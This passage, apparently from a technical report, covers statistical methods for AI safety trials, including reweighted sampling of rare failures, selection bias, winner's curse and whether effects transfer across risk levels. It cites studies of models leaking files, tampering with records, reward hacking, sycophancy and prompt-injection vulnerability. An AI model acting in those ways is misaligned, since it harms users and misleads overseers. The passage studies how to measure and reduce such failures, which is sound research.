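| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Extra continuations of promising outputs | Ability to resume partial outputs |
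| Amplify, Locate, Estimate (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Reversed fine-tuning | Token probabilities of both models |

None of the five studies tested an agent on a long task with tools. Long outputs are difficult for any method that weights whole outputs by p/q, because the weight is a product over tokens. If the model's probability is 2% higher than the proposal's at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight reaches about 400 million. Switching to the original model early limits the weight, but this helps only if the first few tokens largely determine whether the rollout fails.

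### Comparing two arms

An error that changes both arms' harm rates by the same factor cancels out of the relative risk. But an intervention can change where a model fails as well as how often, so a proposal tuned on the control model may cover the treated model's failures much less well.

Suppose a model leaks files by email in 1% of rollouts without an intervention. With the intervention, it leaks by email in 0.2% and through a shared folder in 0.6%, so the harm rate falls by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%. If the team's proposal distribution produces only email leaks, the estimated rates will be 1% and 0.2%, and the intervention will appear to remove four-fifths of the harm. Real protection can be this narrow. Sakib and colleagues tested a defence that helped against only one route of attack.

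Reichherzer and colleagues provide evidence of this error. In one coding task, they compared an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same fine-tuning run, which can stand in for control and intervention. Direct sampling gave failure rates of 0.39% and 0.012%, a 32-fold reduction. Reweighting one amplified batch gave about 1.3 times the true rate for the earlier checkpoint but about 1% of the true rate for the later one, so the estimated reduction would have been roughly 3,300-fold. The amplified batch included the same program for 90% of the earlier checkpoint's failures but for none of the later checkpoint's. Extrapolating the slope was more accurate for the later checkpoint but overestimated the earlier checkpoint's rate fivefold, so it would also have overestimated the reduction, at about 125-fold.

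Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they kept the model the same but widened the definition of harm after sampling. Proposals tuned to the original definition underestimated the new harm rate by about 60%, whereas most versions of Weighted Ensemble were within 2%. The cause was again that the proposals had been tuned to produce only some of the failures that now counted.

### Safeguards

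The best protection is to build a separate proposal for each arm, with the same procedure and budget. Kim and colleagues do this for each model they test, and one of their templates shows why. On that template, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the number of cups of water was 1, while the other two models failed too rarely to analyse. The treated model's proposal has to come from a fresh search for its own failures. In the coding task, Reichherzer and colleagues also used a labelled pilot to choose how far to amplify, but the estimate for the later checkpoint was still only 1.6% of the true rate.

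A fresh search can miss failures too, so the team should keep a share λ of ordinary samples from the model under study. The proposal becomes the mixture (1 − λ)q + λp, and no weight can exceed 1/λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.1. Kim and colleagues used shares from 10% to 50%, and their savings usually changed little, although the largest fell from 156 times to 83 times.

The cap holds only if the team chooses between the two sources once per rollout. Angell and colleagues mix the models at every token, so every possible output can still be sampled, but the cap on the weight then multiplies with each token. A mixture also can't reveal failures if it includes too few ordinary samples to contain them. In the file-leak example, λ = 0.1 reduces the weight of a folder leak from 40 to about 8, but a batch of 500 still has only about a 0.2% chance of including one.

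Plain Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the model and counts failures, provides an independent check on the weighted estimate. At a harm rate of 1%, 10,000 rollouts give a standard error of a tenth of the rate, which is precise enough for this check. Much rarer failures would require too many rollouts to reach the same precision, but a smaller sample can still expose a serious error. For the later checkpoint, 20,000 ordinary rollouts had a 91% chance of containing at least one failure at the true rate, but would almost certainly have contained none if the reweighted estimate had been correct.

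The team should run this check in both arms and compare the kinds of failure as well as the rates. If the treated model's ordinary failures include a kind that the proposal never produced, the weighted estimate is probably too low even if the two rates agree.

### More rollouts or more models

Four of the methods have the same effect as running more rollouts of the same model on the same prompt, and cross-entropy search has that effect across a set of tasks. Because none of them adds models to the comparison, they reduce rollout noise but not the variance between models. With 20 three-band models per arm, no strata and 100 rollouts per model, a method equivalent to ten times as many rollouts would lower the standard error only from 3.66 to 3.60 points.

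These methods help most when failures are rare and the question is about particular models. A developer choosing between two finished versions of one model needs accurate failure rates for those two versions, and a tenfold saving could make the comparison feasible. The developer would still have to train more models to find out whether a change to training generally makes models safer.

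## Selection effects and how to correct them

Weighting corrects for oversampling because the team knows how much more often it sampled each case. Correction is harder when the team uses a study's own results to choose which models, scenarios or subgroups stay in it. A model may qualify partly through bad luck, which then inflates its measured harm rate.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose 100 models all have a true risk of 10%. A team runs 20 pilot rollouts on each and keeps the models with at least 4 harmful ones. About 13 models pass, with an average pilot rate of 22%, because a model with a 10% risk can pass only if it has more harmful rollouts than the expected 2. In the next 20 rollouts, the same models average 10%. The harm rate seems to have fallen by 12 percentage points, although the team changed nothing. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

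If the team applies an intervention between the two measurements, a before-and-after comparison includes the fall in the intervention's estimated effect. An intervention that halves the risk would appear to cut harm from 22% to 5%, a reduction of more than three-quarters.

Using the rejected models as controls increases the error. The 87 models below the threshold average 8% in the pilot and 10% on retest. Their apparent deterioration adds to the apparent improvement in the selected models, so an intervention with no effect appears to produce a 14-point improvement.

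The remedy is to randomise the selected models after the pilot and run both arms at the same time. Both arms then fall back to their true rates, and the difference between them reflects only the intervention and chance. A second pilot would also give an accurate baseline, but it would not protect against a vendor updating a hosted model between the pilot and the test.

The control rate has to come from new rollouts alone. If a team saved money by adding the 20 pilot rollouts to 20 new ones in the control arm, the control rate would rise to 16%, and an intervention with no effect would appear to reduce the harm rate by 6 percentage points.

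The size of the fall depends on how much of the spread between models is noise. If noise makes up a share *s* of the variance, the expected retest rate is roughly

average rate + (1 − *s*) × (pilot rate − average rate).

In Lynch and colleagues' leaking scenario, noise made up 91% of the spread and the average rate was 3.5%. A model that leaked in 3 of 20 rollouts would therefore be expected to leak in about 4.5% of new ones, rather than 15%. In their fraud scenario, noise made up only 4% of the spread, so a model that tampered with records in 19 of 20 rollouts should tamper at nearly the same rate in new ones. The three-band example is closer to the fraud scenario. Runs that reach the threshold of 4 in 20 average 42% in the pilot and 39% on retest. The drop is small because most of these runs really are high-risk.

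### Scenarios tuned on one model

A scenario that researchers have rewritten until some model fails in it overstates that model's risk relative to the others.

Suppose every model has an average risk of 10% across a family of scenarios. Each model has a 40% risk in one scenario out of five and a 2.5% risk in the rest, but the dangerous scenarios differ from model to model. A researcher tries different scenarios on model A until one makes A fail often, then runs that scenario on four other models. Model A has a 40% risk in that scenario and the others average 10%, so A looks four times as dangerous even though all five models have the same average risk across the family.

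More rollouts would not correct this error, because A really does fail 40% of the time in that scenario. The error comes from treating the scenario as representative.

The prompt-injection results from Sakib and colleagues show that a vulnerability ranking could reverse depending on which model was used to tune the attacks. A tester who developed attacks on Gemini 3 Flash would probably settle on poisoned tool descriptions and find that model far more vulnerable than GPT-4.1, while one who started with GPT-4.1 would probably settle on poisoned tool outputs and find GPT-4.1 more vulnerable.

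Tuning a scenario to produce failures can also bias the comparison between arms. Suppose a researcher tunes a scenario on an untreated model, then tests a version of that model with extra training. If the training changes which scenarios are dangerous without making the model safer overall, harm in the tuned scenario could still fall, for example from 40% to 10%. Adding a system prompt could have the same effect, since even an irrelevant sentence may disrupt a scenario whose wording was adjusted until it produced failures. A randomised control arm does not remove this bias if the tuning favoured failures under the control condition.

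The remedy is to use tuned scenarios only for development and compare the interventions on new ones. The team can list the features that made the tuned scenarios work, such as a deadline and a request to alter a record, and generate new scenarios that share them. It should keep every valid new scenario, without first checking how the models in the trial behave on it.

New scenarios can still have some of the bias if the features suit one model's weaknesses. The team can tune on models that will not take part in the trial, or give every participating model the same number of attempts and run all the resulting scenarios on all of them. Under the second option, with five models in the example, each would average 16%, which is too high by the same amount for every model. For a comparison between arms, the team would have to tune equally under both conditions.

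Fresh scenarios reduce statistical power. Detecting a halving of harm takes about 79 independent rollouts per arm at the tuned rate of 40%, and 432 at the true average of 10%. But the smaller study would only show that the intervention works in a scenario chosen because it produced many failures.

### Strata built from the control arm's outcomes

A team may finish a trial and then ask whether the intervention helped the riskiest runs most. It uses the control runs' outcomes to fit a model that predicts harm from characteristics recorded before assignment, such as size or training data. It then uses the predictions to divide both arms into high-risk and low-risk strata and compares the arms within each stratum.

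*Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) shows that grouping units by predicted risk can cause substantial bias when the predictions are fitted to the control group's outcomes. Each control unit's own outcome then helps to determine its predicted risk, while treated units' outcomes do not affect theirs. The paper concerns policy trials, in which governments want to know how a programme affects the people most in need of help. The characteristics used to predict risk predate the intervention, so this is a different problem from grouping by behaviour that the intervention has already changed.

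A control run that turns out badly by chance raises the predicted risk for runs like it, so it is more likely to land in the high-risk stratum. Control runs that turn out well by chance tend to land in the low-risk stratum. As a result, the intervention's benefit looks too large in the high-risk stratum and too small in the low-risk one, where the intervention may even seem to cause harm.

The size of the bias is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a team trains runs with many different recipes, with two control runs and two treated runs for each. Every recipe has the same average harm rate of 20%, individual runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the intervention does nothing. The team predicts a recipe's risk from the average of its two control runs and splits the recipes at the median. If the rates are roughly normal, the results are:

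| Stratum | Control rate | Intervention rate | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High predicted risk | 25.6% | 20% | 5.6 points |
| Low predicted risk | 14.4% | 20% | −5.6 points |
| All runs | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

The overall estimate is correct, but the stratum estimates suggest that the developer should apply the intervention to half of its recipes and withhold it from the rest. The bias would halve with eight control runs per recipe instead of two. The bias is worse when the risk model uses many characteristics and is fitted to few runs, as is usual in AI experiments.

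The team would need new control runs here. Sampling new rollouts from the existing runs corrects for regression to the mean, but it would not help with this problem. Chance events during training really did make the control runs in the high stratum worse than average, and they would still be worse in new rollouts.

Abadie and colleagues propose methods that correct the bias, and the World Bank's blog Development Impact describes two of them. In *leave-one-out* prediction, the analyst refits the risk model for each control unit, omitting that unit so that its outcome cannot affect its prediction. Treated units get predictions from the full control arm. In the example, each control run's predicted risk would come from the other control run with the same recipe. A run's own outcome would no longer influence its stratum, and the control rate would average 20% in both strata.

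*Repeated split-sample* estimation keeps prediction and comparison apart:

1. Divide the control arm at random into a prediction group and an estimation group.
2. Fit the risk model to the prediction group.
3. Use the model to place the estimation group and the treated units in strata, and compare them within each stratum.
4. Repeat with many different divisions and average the results.

According to Development Impact, both methods beat the standard procedure in the simulations, and repeated splitting seemed to perform best. Leave-one-out can probably overcorrect when the characteristics predict little, because omitting a run with a high harm rate lowers the average of the remaining runs and makes the prediction for the omitted run slightly too low. Splitting avoids this but leaves fewer control runs for each comparison. With only ten control runs, an even split would leave five to fit the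 risk model and five to fill the strata.

AI teams can often avoid the problem by fitting the risk model to pilot data or to control runs from an earlier trial. Errors in this model make the strata less useful, but they affect both arms alike.

### The winner's curse in adaptive enrichment

When an adaptive enrichment trial narrows its population, the group it keeps often did well in the first stage partly by chance. Including the first-stage results in the final estimate then exaggerates the effect, a bias called the *winner's curse*.

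Suppose an intervention reduces harm by 5 points in each of two groups of models, and the first stage estimates each effect with a standard error of 5 points. If the team keeps whichever group looks better, that group's first estimate averages 7.8 points. Pooling it with the estimate from an equally large second stage still gives an average of 6.4 points. With four groups, the selected group's first estimate would average 10.1 points.

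The losing group's estimate is biased downward. It averages 2.2 points after the first stage, and the group has no second stage to offset the chance error. Averaging the two groups' final estimates therefore gives 4.3 points, which is too low.

#### Correcting the estimate

The simplest correction is to ignore the first-stage data. The resulting estimate is unbiased because the second-stage units played no part in the selection, but it discards useful information. Li, Stallard and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased estimation in two-stage adaptive enrichment designs*, recover some of that information. They calculate the expected second-stage result, given the pooled result, the first-stage results of the dropped groups and the selection the trial made. Their estimate has the smallest variance of any that stays unbiased after the selection.

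Let X be the pooled estimate for the selected population, v its standard error, and r the number of first-stage units in that population divided by the number of second-stage units. The trial would have made the same selection only if the first-stage estimate lay between two limits, L and U. The corrected estimate is

X + v√r × [φ(b) − φ(a)] / [Φ(b) − Φ(a)],

where a = √r(L − X)/v and b = √r(U − X)/v. φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point under it. When there is only a lower limit, the added term is always negative, and it is largest when the pooled estimate is close to the limit or below it.

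The worked example comes from ENRICH, a trial of surgery for two types of brain haemorrhage. Li and colleagues simplified the trial to a single interim analysis after 200 of 300 patients, and simulated the results of each stage to match the published totals. The simplified trial continues with everyone if the first-stage effect on a disability score exceeds 0.025. The first stage gave 0.063 and the second 0.045, for a pooled estimate of 0.057. The correction lowers this to 0.042, slightly below the second-stage result. This can happen because the formula uses an expected second-stage result instead of the observed one.

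They also simulated 100,000 trials in each of five situations, with two equally common subgroups, 100 patients per stage and outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. The trial continued with everyone if the overall first-stage effect exceeded 0.3. If not, it continued with only the better subgroup when that subgroup's effect exceeded 0.3, and stopped otherwise. The table shows results from three of the situations.

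| True effects in the two subgroups | Population kept | Share of trials | Bias of pooled estimate | Squared error, pooled | Squared error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Everyone | 84% | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 and 0 | Everyone | 40% | 0.097 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 and 0 | First subgroup | 37% | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| 0 and 0 | Everyone | 7% | 0.195 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
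| 0 and 0 | First subgroup | 10% | 0.139 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The corrected estimate had almost no bias in any row, but it always had more variance than the pooled estimate. In the first row, the correction removed a bias of 0.029 from an effect of 0.5 but increased the variance by about 52%. In the third row, the pooled estimate was already nearly unbiased, and the correction increased the variance by 78% for almost no benefit. The correction was still better than discarding the first stage, which would have given a squared error of 0.040 in every row.

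The correction was most useful when the treatment did nothing. About 27% of those trials continued anyway, and the average estimated effect among those that continued with everyone was nearly 0.2. Correcting that estimate tripled its variance but reduced total squared error by 28%, because the bias had been so large. A team can't know in advance which row applies to its trial, but if its main worry is adopting a useless intervention, the extra variance is probably worth accepting.

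The pooled estimate can also be too low after selection. When both effects were 0.5 and the trial narrowed to one subgroup, the bias was about −0.02. The trial narrowed to one subgroup only if the overall result was disappointing, which also limited how large the observed effect in that subgroup could be.

The formula assumes normally distributed estimates, which is a poor approximation in an AI trial whose first stage contains ten high-band runs per arm. It also requires the limits L and U. If a team drops some models after watching a dashboard, these limits can't be determined, because nobody can say which other results would have led to the same decision.

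#### Softening the selection

Shao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Adaptive Enrichment Design for Power Enhancement*, change the selection itself. Instead of enrolling only the winner, their trial adjusts the mix of subgroups gradually. After the first stage, it chooses the share p of the whole trial that should come from the first subgroup by maximising

[pτ₁ + (1 − p)τ₂] / √[pV₁ + (1 − p)V₂] − λ[p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

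Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the estimated effects in the two subgroups, V₁ and V₂ measure how noisy those estimates are, and q is the first subgroup's share of the target population. The first term is higher for a mix in which the effect is large relative to its noise. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p equals q and grows as the trial's population moves away from the target. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty makes the choice gradual, because if λ is zero and the subgroups are equally noisy, the rule enrols only the subgroup with the larger estimated effect in the second stage.

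Each simulated trial had 1,000 participants, half in each stage, with two equally common subgroups and outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the percentage of trials with a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| True effects | No adaptation | λ = 0 | λ = 0.21 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Keep only the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
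| 0.10 and 0.15 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 63.0 | 64.1 |
| 0 and 0.40 | 92.7 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 98.8 |

Keeping only the winner produced false positives in 7.1% of trials, while the gradual rule stayed near 5%. The evidence for extra power, which the paper's title claims, is weaker. When the subgroups differed little, the best version of the rule had 1.7 points more power than a trial with no adaptation, which is within simulation error. When they differed a lot, adaptation raised power by several points, but adding the penalty reduced that gain. The results in different columns also come from tests of different hypotheses, because each design estimates the effect in a different population.

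The penalty's clearest benefit is that it makes the planned subgroup shares more stable across trials. When the effects were 0.10 and 0.15, the first subgroup's planned share had a standard deviation across trials of 24 percentage points without a penalty and 7.5 points with λ = 0.21, but the typical error of the final estimate fell by only 4%. When the effects were 0 and 0.40, the same penalty increased the error by 12%. Shao and colleagues conclude that no single value of λ is best everywhere. In a separate simulation with no true effect, stronger penalties brought the bias closer to zero.

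The penalty also changes the estimand. With subgroup effects of 0 and 0.40, the estimand is an average effect of 0.30 if λ is zero and 0.22 if λ is 1, because a stronger penalty keeps more of the unresponsive subgroup. Error bars have to account for the different mix that another first stage would have produced, and Shao and colleagues derive a variance formula that does so. The formula assumes that the effect in each subgroup stays the same between stages, which might not hold if a hosted model is updated.

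A developer can weight the subgroup estimates by each subgroup's share of its own models or traffic. The result is usually more useful to the developer than the average effect across the mix of subgroups the trial enrolled, although some bias against the unlucky group will remain. For most small AI panels, a fixed population with planned oversampling of the risky strata is easier to interpret than either adaptive method.

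### What to fix before the trial

All four biases are easier to prevent than to correct, and the corrections that exist depend on knowing what the team would have done with other results. A dated plan provides that information. For a study of training runs like those in the three-band example, it might contain the following:

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Primary estimand | Average reduction in the harm rate, in percentage points, across all runs of the current training process, in scenarios that nobody used for tuning |
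| Strata | High-risk and low-risk runs, based on 20 pilot rollouts under the control condition |
| Cut-off | High-risk if at least 4 of the 20 are harmful |
| Weights | 14% for the high-risk stratum and 86% for the low-risk one, their shares among all candidate runs |
| Selection rule | Every randomised run stays in the analysis, and the population does not change during the trial |

The estimand should come first because the other entries depend on it. In the three-band example, a team that chooses between equal and population weights after seeing the results can more than double its headline figure without altering any data.

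Teams have similar freedom in choosing cut-offs. A team that tries four cut-offs and reports the most favourable result may raise its false-positive rate from 5% to as much as 20%. If it has good reasons to examine several, it can name one as primary and present the others as checks on whether the conclusion depends on the cut-off.

An adaptive trial needs a more detailed selection rule. The plan should set the boundaries in advance, as Kojima and colleagues do, and name the method for correcting the final estimate. If the trial uses a penalty, the team should choose λ by simulating the trial under several plausible patterns of effects. The team can also run the complete analysis code on the simulated results, which often reveals decisions the written plan left open.

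The plan should also cover events that are likely in AI experiments, such as a crashed training run, a vendor's update or a floor effect like the one Cooper and Velásquez had prepared for. Teams will still find unexpected patterns, which they can report as exploratory results to test on new models and scenarios.

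## Whether an effect in high-risk models holds in others

Suppose an enriched trial uses only high-band runs from the three-band population and finds that an intervention lowers harm from 50% to 25%. The developer wants to apply the intervention to every run, including the 90% that the trial left out. Predicting its effect on those runs requires three assumptions: that the effect is constant on some scale, that the developer knows which scale, and that high-risk runs differ from the others only in how often they fail.

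Reweighting the trial's result cannot replace these assumptions. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, note that reweighting works only if the trial included every kind of unit found in the population of interest. An enriched trial does not meet this condition because it excludes low-risk models by design.

### Which scale stays constant

The three-band example assumes a constant relative risk, so the risk difference varies fiftyfold. Colnet and colleagues describe the same pattern in a real blood-pressure therapy, which reduced the five-year risk of stroke by 40% at baseline risks of both 1.5% and 20%. To prevent one stroke, doctors would need to treat 167 of the lower-risk patients but only 13 of the higher-risk ones.

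A third scale is the odds ratio,

[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

where p₀ and p₁ are again the harm rates under control and under the intervention. When both rates are below about 10%, the odds ratio and the relative risk are nearly equal, as *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* notes. A trial in low-risk models therefore can't show which of the two is constant. If harm falls from 1% to 0.5%, a constant relative risk predicts a fall from 50% to 25% in the high band, while a constant odds ratio predicts a fall to only 33%.

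Testing only a very risky model can also understate how much an intervention reduces relative risk in safer ones. Suppose an intervention divides the odds of harm by three in every model. In a model that causes harm 95% of the time, about as often as Grok 4.3 tampered with records, the rate falls to 86%, a relative risk of 0.91. In a model that causes harm 10% of the time, the rate falls to 3.6%, a relative risk of 0.36. A team that tested only the first model and assumed a constant relative risk would expect the intervention to remove about a tenth of the harm in the second, but it would remove nearly two-thirds.

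*Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* (Wang, Boissel and Nony, 2009) points out that doctors usually assume a constant relative risk or a constant odds ratio on purely empirical grounds. It proposes, as a hypothesis to test, a model in which patients at moderate risk benefit most. A constant odds ratio also makes the absolute benefit largest at intermediate baseline risk. With an odds ratio of one-third, the benefit peaks at 27 percentage points when baseline risk is 63%.

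Colnet and colleagues give a more principled way to choose. An intervention can prevent harm only in rollouts that would otherwise have been harmful, and can cause harm only in rollouts that would otherwise have been harmless. If it prevents a share *g* of the harmful ones and turns a share *b* of the harmless ones harmful, then

p₁ = p₀(1 − *g*) + (1 − p₀)*b*.

If the intervention never causes harm, *b* is zero and the relative risk is 1 − *g* at every baseline, provided *g* is the same in every model. If it only causes harm, the ratio of the harmless rates is constant. If it both prevents and causes harm, no simple ratio is constant, and a trial at one baseline risk can't estimate *g* and *b* separately.

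Each row of the table below is consistent with the trial's result of 50% falling to 25%.

| Assumption | Middle band, from 10% | Low band, from 1% | All runs, from 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk difference of 25 points | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Constant relative risk of 0.5 | 5% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Constant odds ratio of 0.33 | 3.6% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Prevents 51% of harm, causes harm in 1% of harmless rollouts | 5.8% | 1.5% | 5.1% |

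The choice between a constant relative risk and a constant odds ratio changes the overall prediction by only half a point, because more than half of the fall comes from the high band, which the trial measured. The last row matters more, because there the intervention still reduces harm overall but makes any model with a baseline risk below about 1.9% more dangerous. A developer whose products are all in the low band would be worse off adopting it.

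*A sensitivity analysis framework for the treatment effect measure* (Jackson, Baker and Bowden, 2012) presents a method for combining medical trials using a family of effect measures, to see whether the conclusion depends on the measure. An AI team can more simply publish its prediction for untested models under each plausible assumption, as in the table.

### Why a pooled odds ratio can mislead

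Even when every stratum has the same odds ratio, the pooled population usually has a different one. In the third row of the table, the odds ratio is 0.33 in each stratum. In the pooled population, harm falls from 8.6% to 3.8%, an odds ratio of 0.42, so the intervention looks weaker there than in any single stratum.

This is because the odds of an average rate differ from the average of the odds. Under control, the average of the bands' odds is 0.139, but the average rate of 8.6% gives odds of 0.094. Under the intervention, the two figures are 0.046 and 0.039. Pooling therefore shrinks the control odds by a third and the intervention odds by a sixth, which brings the two arms' odds closer together.

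As in the trials that Chu and colleagues simulated, a larger study does not remove the difference between the adjusted and unadjusted odds ratios, which can be very large. *Making apples from oranges* gives an example in which a treatment multiplies the odds by 10 at every level of a strongly predictive characteristic, but the odds ratio for the whole population is about 1.6. If only one of two teams adjusts for pilot risk, they can report very different odds ratios from the same data and both be correct.

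A pooled relative risk is an average of the strata's relative risks, weighted by each stratum's share of the harm under the control condition. The low band makes up 60% of runs but only 7% of that harm. If an intervention halved risk in the upper two bands and doubled it in the low band, the pooled relative risk would be 0.60, a 40% reduction, even though most runs had become riskier.

### Models that fail equally often but respond differently

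The assumption that high-risk models differ from others only in their failure rate is the hardest to defend. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against it. Consistency training trains a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across repeated samples, using its own outputs instead of human labels. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models to show one of four failures, then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the failure again.

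In five of the seven methods, the model generates answers, a procedure selects or revises them, and the model then trains on the result. The average changes for these five, in models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, were:

| Failure | Rate before | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +4.2 points |
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −9.1 points |
| Reliance on a misleading cue in the training data | 40.3% | −0.3 points |
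| Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning | 18.0% | −1.8 points |

Sycophancy and reward hacking started at almost the same rate and moved in opposite directions, so nobody could have predicted both results from baseline risk alone. Results also varied widely between runs. The method that reduced reward hacking most lowered it by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points.

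Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces sycophancy because it is a stable habit, but tends to disrupt reward hacking because it consists of varied tricks. In support, they found that when two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, the answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is only indirect, because it compares two models, while the theory concerns stability within one model.

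Models can also respond differently to the same training even when the failure is the same. On average, the five methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version.

The other two methods train a model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it responds to the same prompt without one. They increased sycophancy by 18.8 and 10.0 points. Irpan and colleagues had earlier applied such training to ordinary models and found that it reinforced good behaviour. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before this training. An ordinary model usually answers honestly without the cue, so it learns to answer honestly with it too, whereas their models were often sycophantic even without the cue and learned to be sycophantic more consistently. If this explanation is right, an enriched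 trial on sycophantic models would get the direction of the effect wrong for most models in use. However, the comparison is between two studies, and the high-risk models were made sycophantic artificially, by training on about 20 examples.

### Evidence that effects carry over

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging results from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They then applied a leading method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In all ten cases, the larger model also improved on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

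Chen and colleagues enriched the project in much the same way as a clinical trial. They used a model for a given failure only if its safety score on every benchmark was between 0.05 and 0.9, and among those models they chose the one with the most room to improve. They measured success as the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that a method closed. When the score is the share of safe answers, this measure equals one minus the relative risk, so comparing it across models assumes that relative risk is the right scale.

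These results are good evidence that an effect can persist when model size changes, but weaker evidence about baseline risk, because a larger model is not necessarily safer. Methods also transferred much less well to new tests when the agents had developed them on a narrow set. One method closed 70.9% of the gap on the only prompt-injection benchmark the agents had worked on. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse.

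The two studies are compatible. In the automated-researcher project, each method targeted one failure and had to work on several tests of that failure, so the method may have acted on something that models of different sizes share. Consistency training doesn't target a specific failure and strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. A team has better grounds for extrapolating an effect to safer models if it knows how the intervention works and has reason to think it works the same way in those models.

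### The false trend of change on baseline

A team with results from several models may plot each model's reduction in harm against its baseline rate to see whether riskier models benefit more. If both numbers use the same control rollouts, the plot shows a trend even when none exists. When a model's control sample happens to overstate its rate of harm, its measured baseline and reduction are both too high by the same amount.

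Suppose 12 models all have a true risk of 20%, each gets 20 rollouts per arm, and the intervention does nothing. On average, apparent benefit rises by one point for each extra point of measured baseline risk, and the correlation between the two is about 0.7. More generally, if the true risk difference is the same in every model, the expected slope of apparent benefit against measured baseline equals the share of the baseline spread that is noise. That share was 91% in the leaking scenario from Lynch and colleagues, so an intervention with no effect would seem to help the riskiest models most. In their fraud scenario it was 4%, so the false trend would be barely visible.

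Converting the reductions to percentages does not help, because the control rate is then in the denominator and its error still affects both axes.

The simplest remedy is to use separate control rollouts for the two axes, such as a pilot for the baseline and new rollouts for the reduction. This removes the false trend, but noise in the baseline then flattens any real trend. In the three-band example, where the intervention halves every risk, the true slope is 0.5. With 20 rollouts per model for the baseline, the expected slope is 0.56 if both axes use the same control rollouts and 0.44 if they use separate ones.

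### Estimating how the effect depends on baseline

A *hierarchical model* deals with both errors by treating each model's true baseline and true effect as unknown quantities. The version needed here is a logistic mixed model in which the two can be correlated. For model *j*, let

logit(p₀ⱼ) = αⱼ and logit(p₁ⱼ) = αⱼ + δⱼ,

where logit is the logarithm of the odds, αⱼ is the baseline and δⱼ is the effect, which is negative when the intervention helps. The harmful rollouts in each arm follow a binomial distribution with these rates. The pairs (αⱼ, δⱼ) come from a joint normal distribution with means μ_α and μ_δ, standard deviations σ_α and σ_δ, and a correlation ρ. The expected effect at baseline α is then

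μ_δ + ρ(σ_δ/σ_α)(α − μ_α).

A negative ρ means the intervention reduces the odds of harm by a larger factor in riskier models. If σ_δ is zero, every model has the same odds ratio. Replacing the logit with a logarithm gives the version for relative risks. The correlation may be clear on one scale and absent on the other, so anyone reporting an interaction has to state which scale they used.

The hierarchical model uses the counts in each arm directly, without first calculating an effect for each AI model. *Estimation of Effect Heterogeneity in Rare Events Meta-Analysis* recommends this when events are sparse, including when some studies have none. AI teams can therefore keep models in the analysis even if they had no harmful rollouts.

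Fitting such a model also produces *partial pooling*, which moves each model's estimated effect towards the average, and moves it further if that model's data are noisy. For example, suppose harm falls by 20 points in one model, with a standard error of 10, while the panel's average fall is 5 points and true effects vary around it with a standard deviation of 5. The model's own result gets a weight of 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2, so its pooled estimate is 8 points. If the fit includes a correlation between baseline risk and effect, estimates move towards the fitted line instead of the overall average. The estimate for a low-risk model with little data then depends mostly on the high-risk models, and it may look precise even though it relies on the assumption that the line continues to low baseline risks.

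Rosenman and Miratrix (2023), in *Designing experiments toward shrinkage estimation*, show how to plan a trial for a related kind of pooling. Their method moves each stratum's result from a randomised trial towards the result for the same stratum in an earlier observational study. The fraction of the distance is the same in every stratum:

sum of the trial estimates' variances / sum of the squared gaps between the two sets of estimates.

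With five strata, standard errors of 4 points and gaps of 8 points, the fraction is 80/320, or a quarter. The method gives less weight to the earlier study when the two sources disagree. For the earlier study, an AI team might use incident records from deployments that had already adopted the intervention. The estimator is guaranteed to have a lower total squared error than the trial alone if four times the largest variance is less than the sum of the variances. This requires at least five strata, which is more than most AI panels have.

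Rosenman and Miratrix then choose the number of units in each stratum and arm to minimise the expected error of the pooled estimates. Without limits, the calculation could assign no units to a stratum for which the earlier study seemed accurate enough, leaving no results for that stratum if stakeholders later wanted to use the trial alone. They therefore add guardrails that keep every stratum's own estimate reasonably precise. A team that plans to model how the effect varies with baseline risk needs the same protection in its low-risk stratum, although Rosenman and Miratrix's method does not model that relationship.

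### What a few models can reveal

Studies with the usual number of models can detect only strong correlations between baseline risk and an intervention's effect. Even with unlimited rollouts, a study of 12 models has an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true correlation is at least about 0.73. The required correlation is about 0.59 with 20 models and 0.39 with 50. Seeing no trend across a dozen models is therefore poor evidence that the effect is the same at every level of baseline risk.

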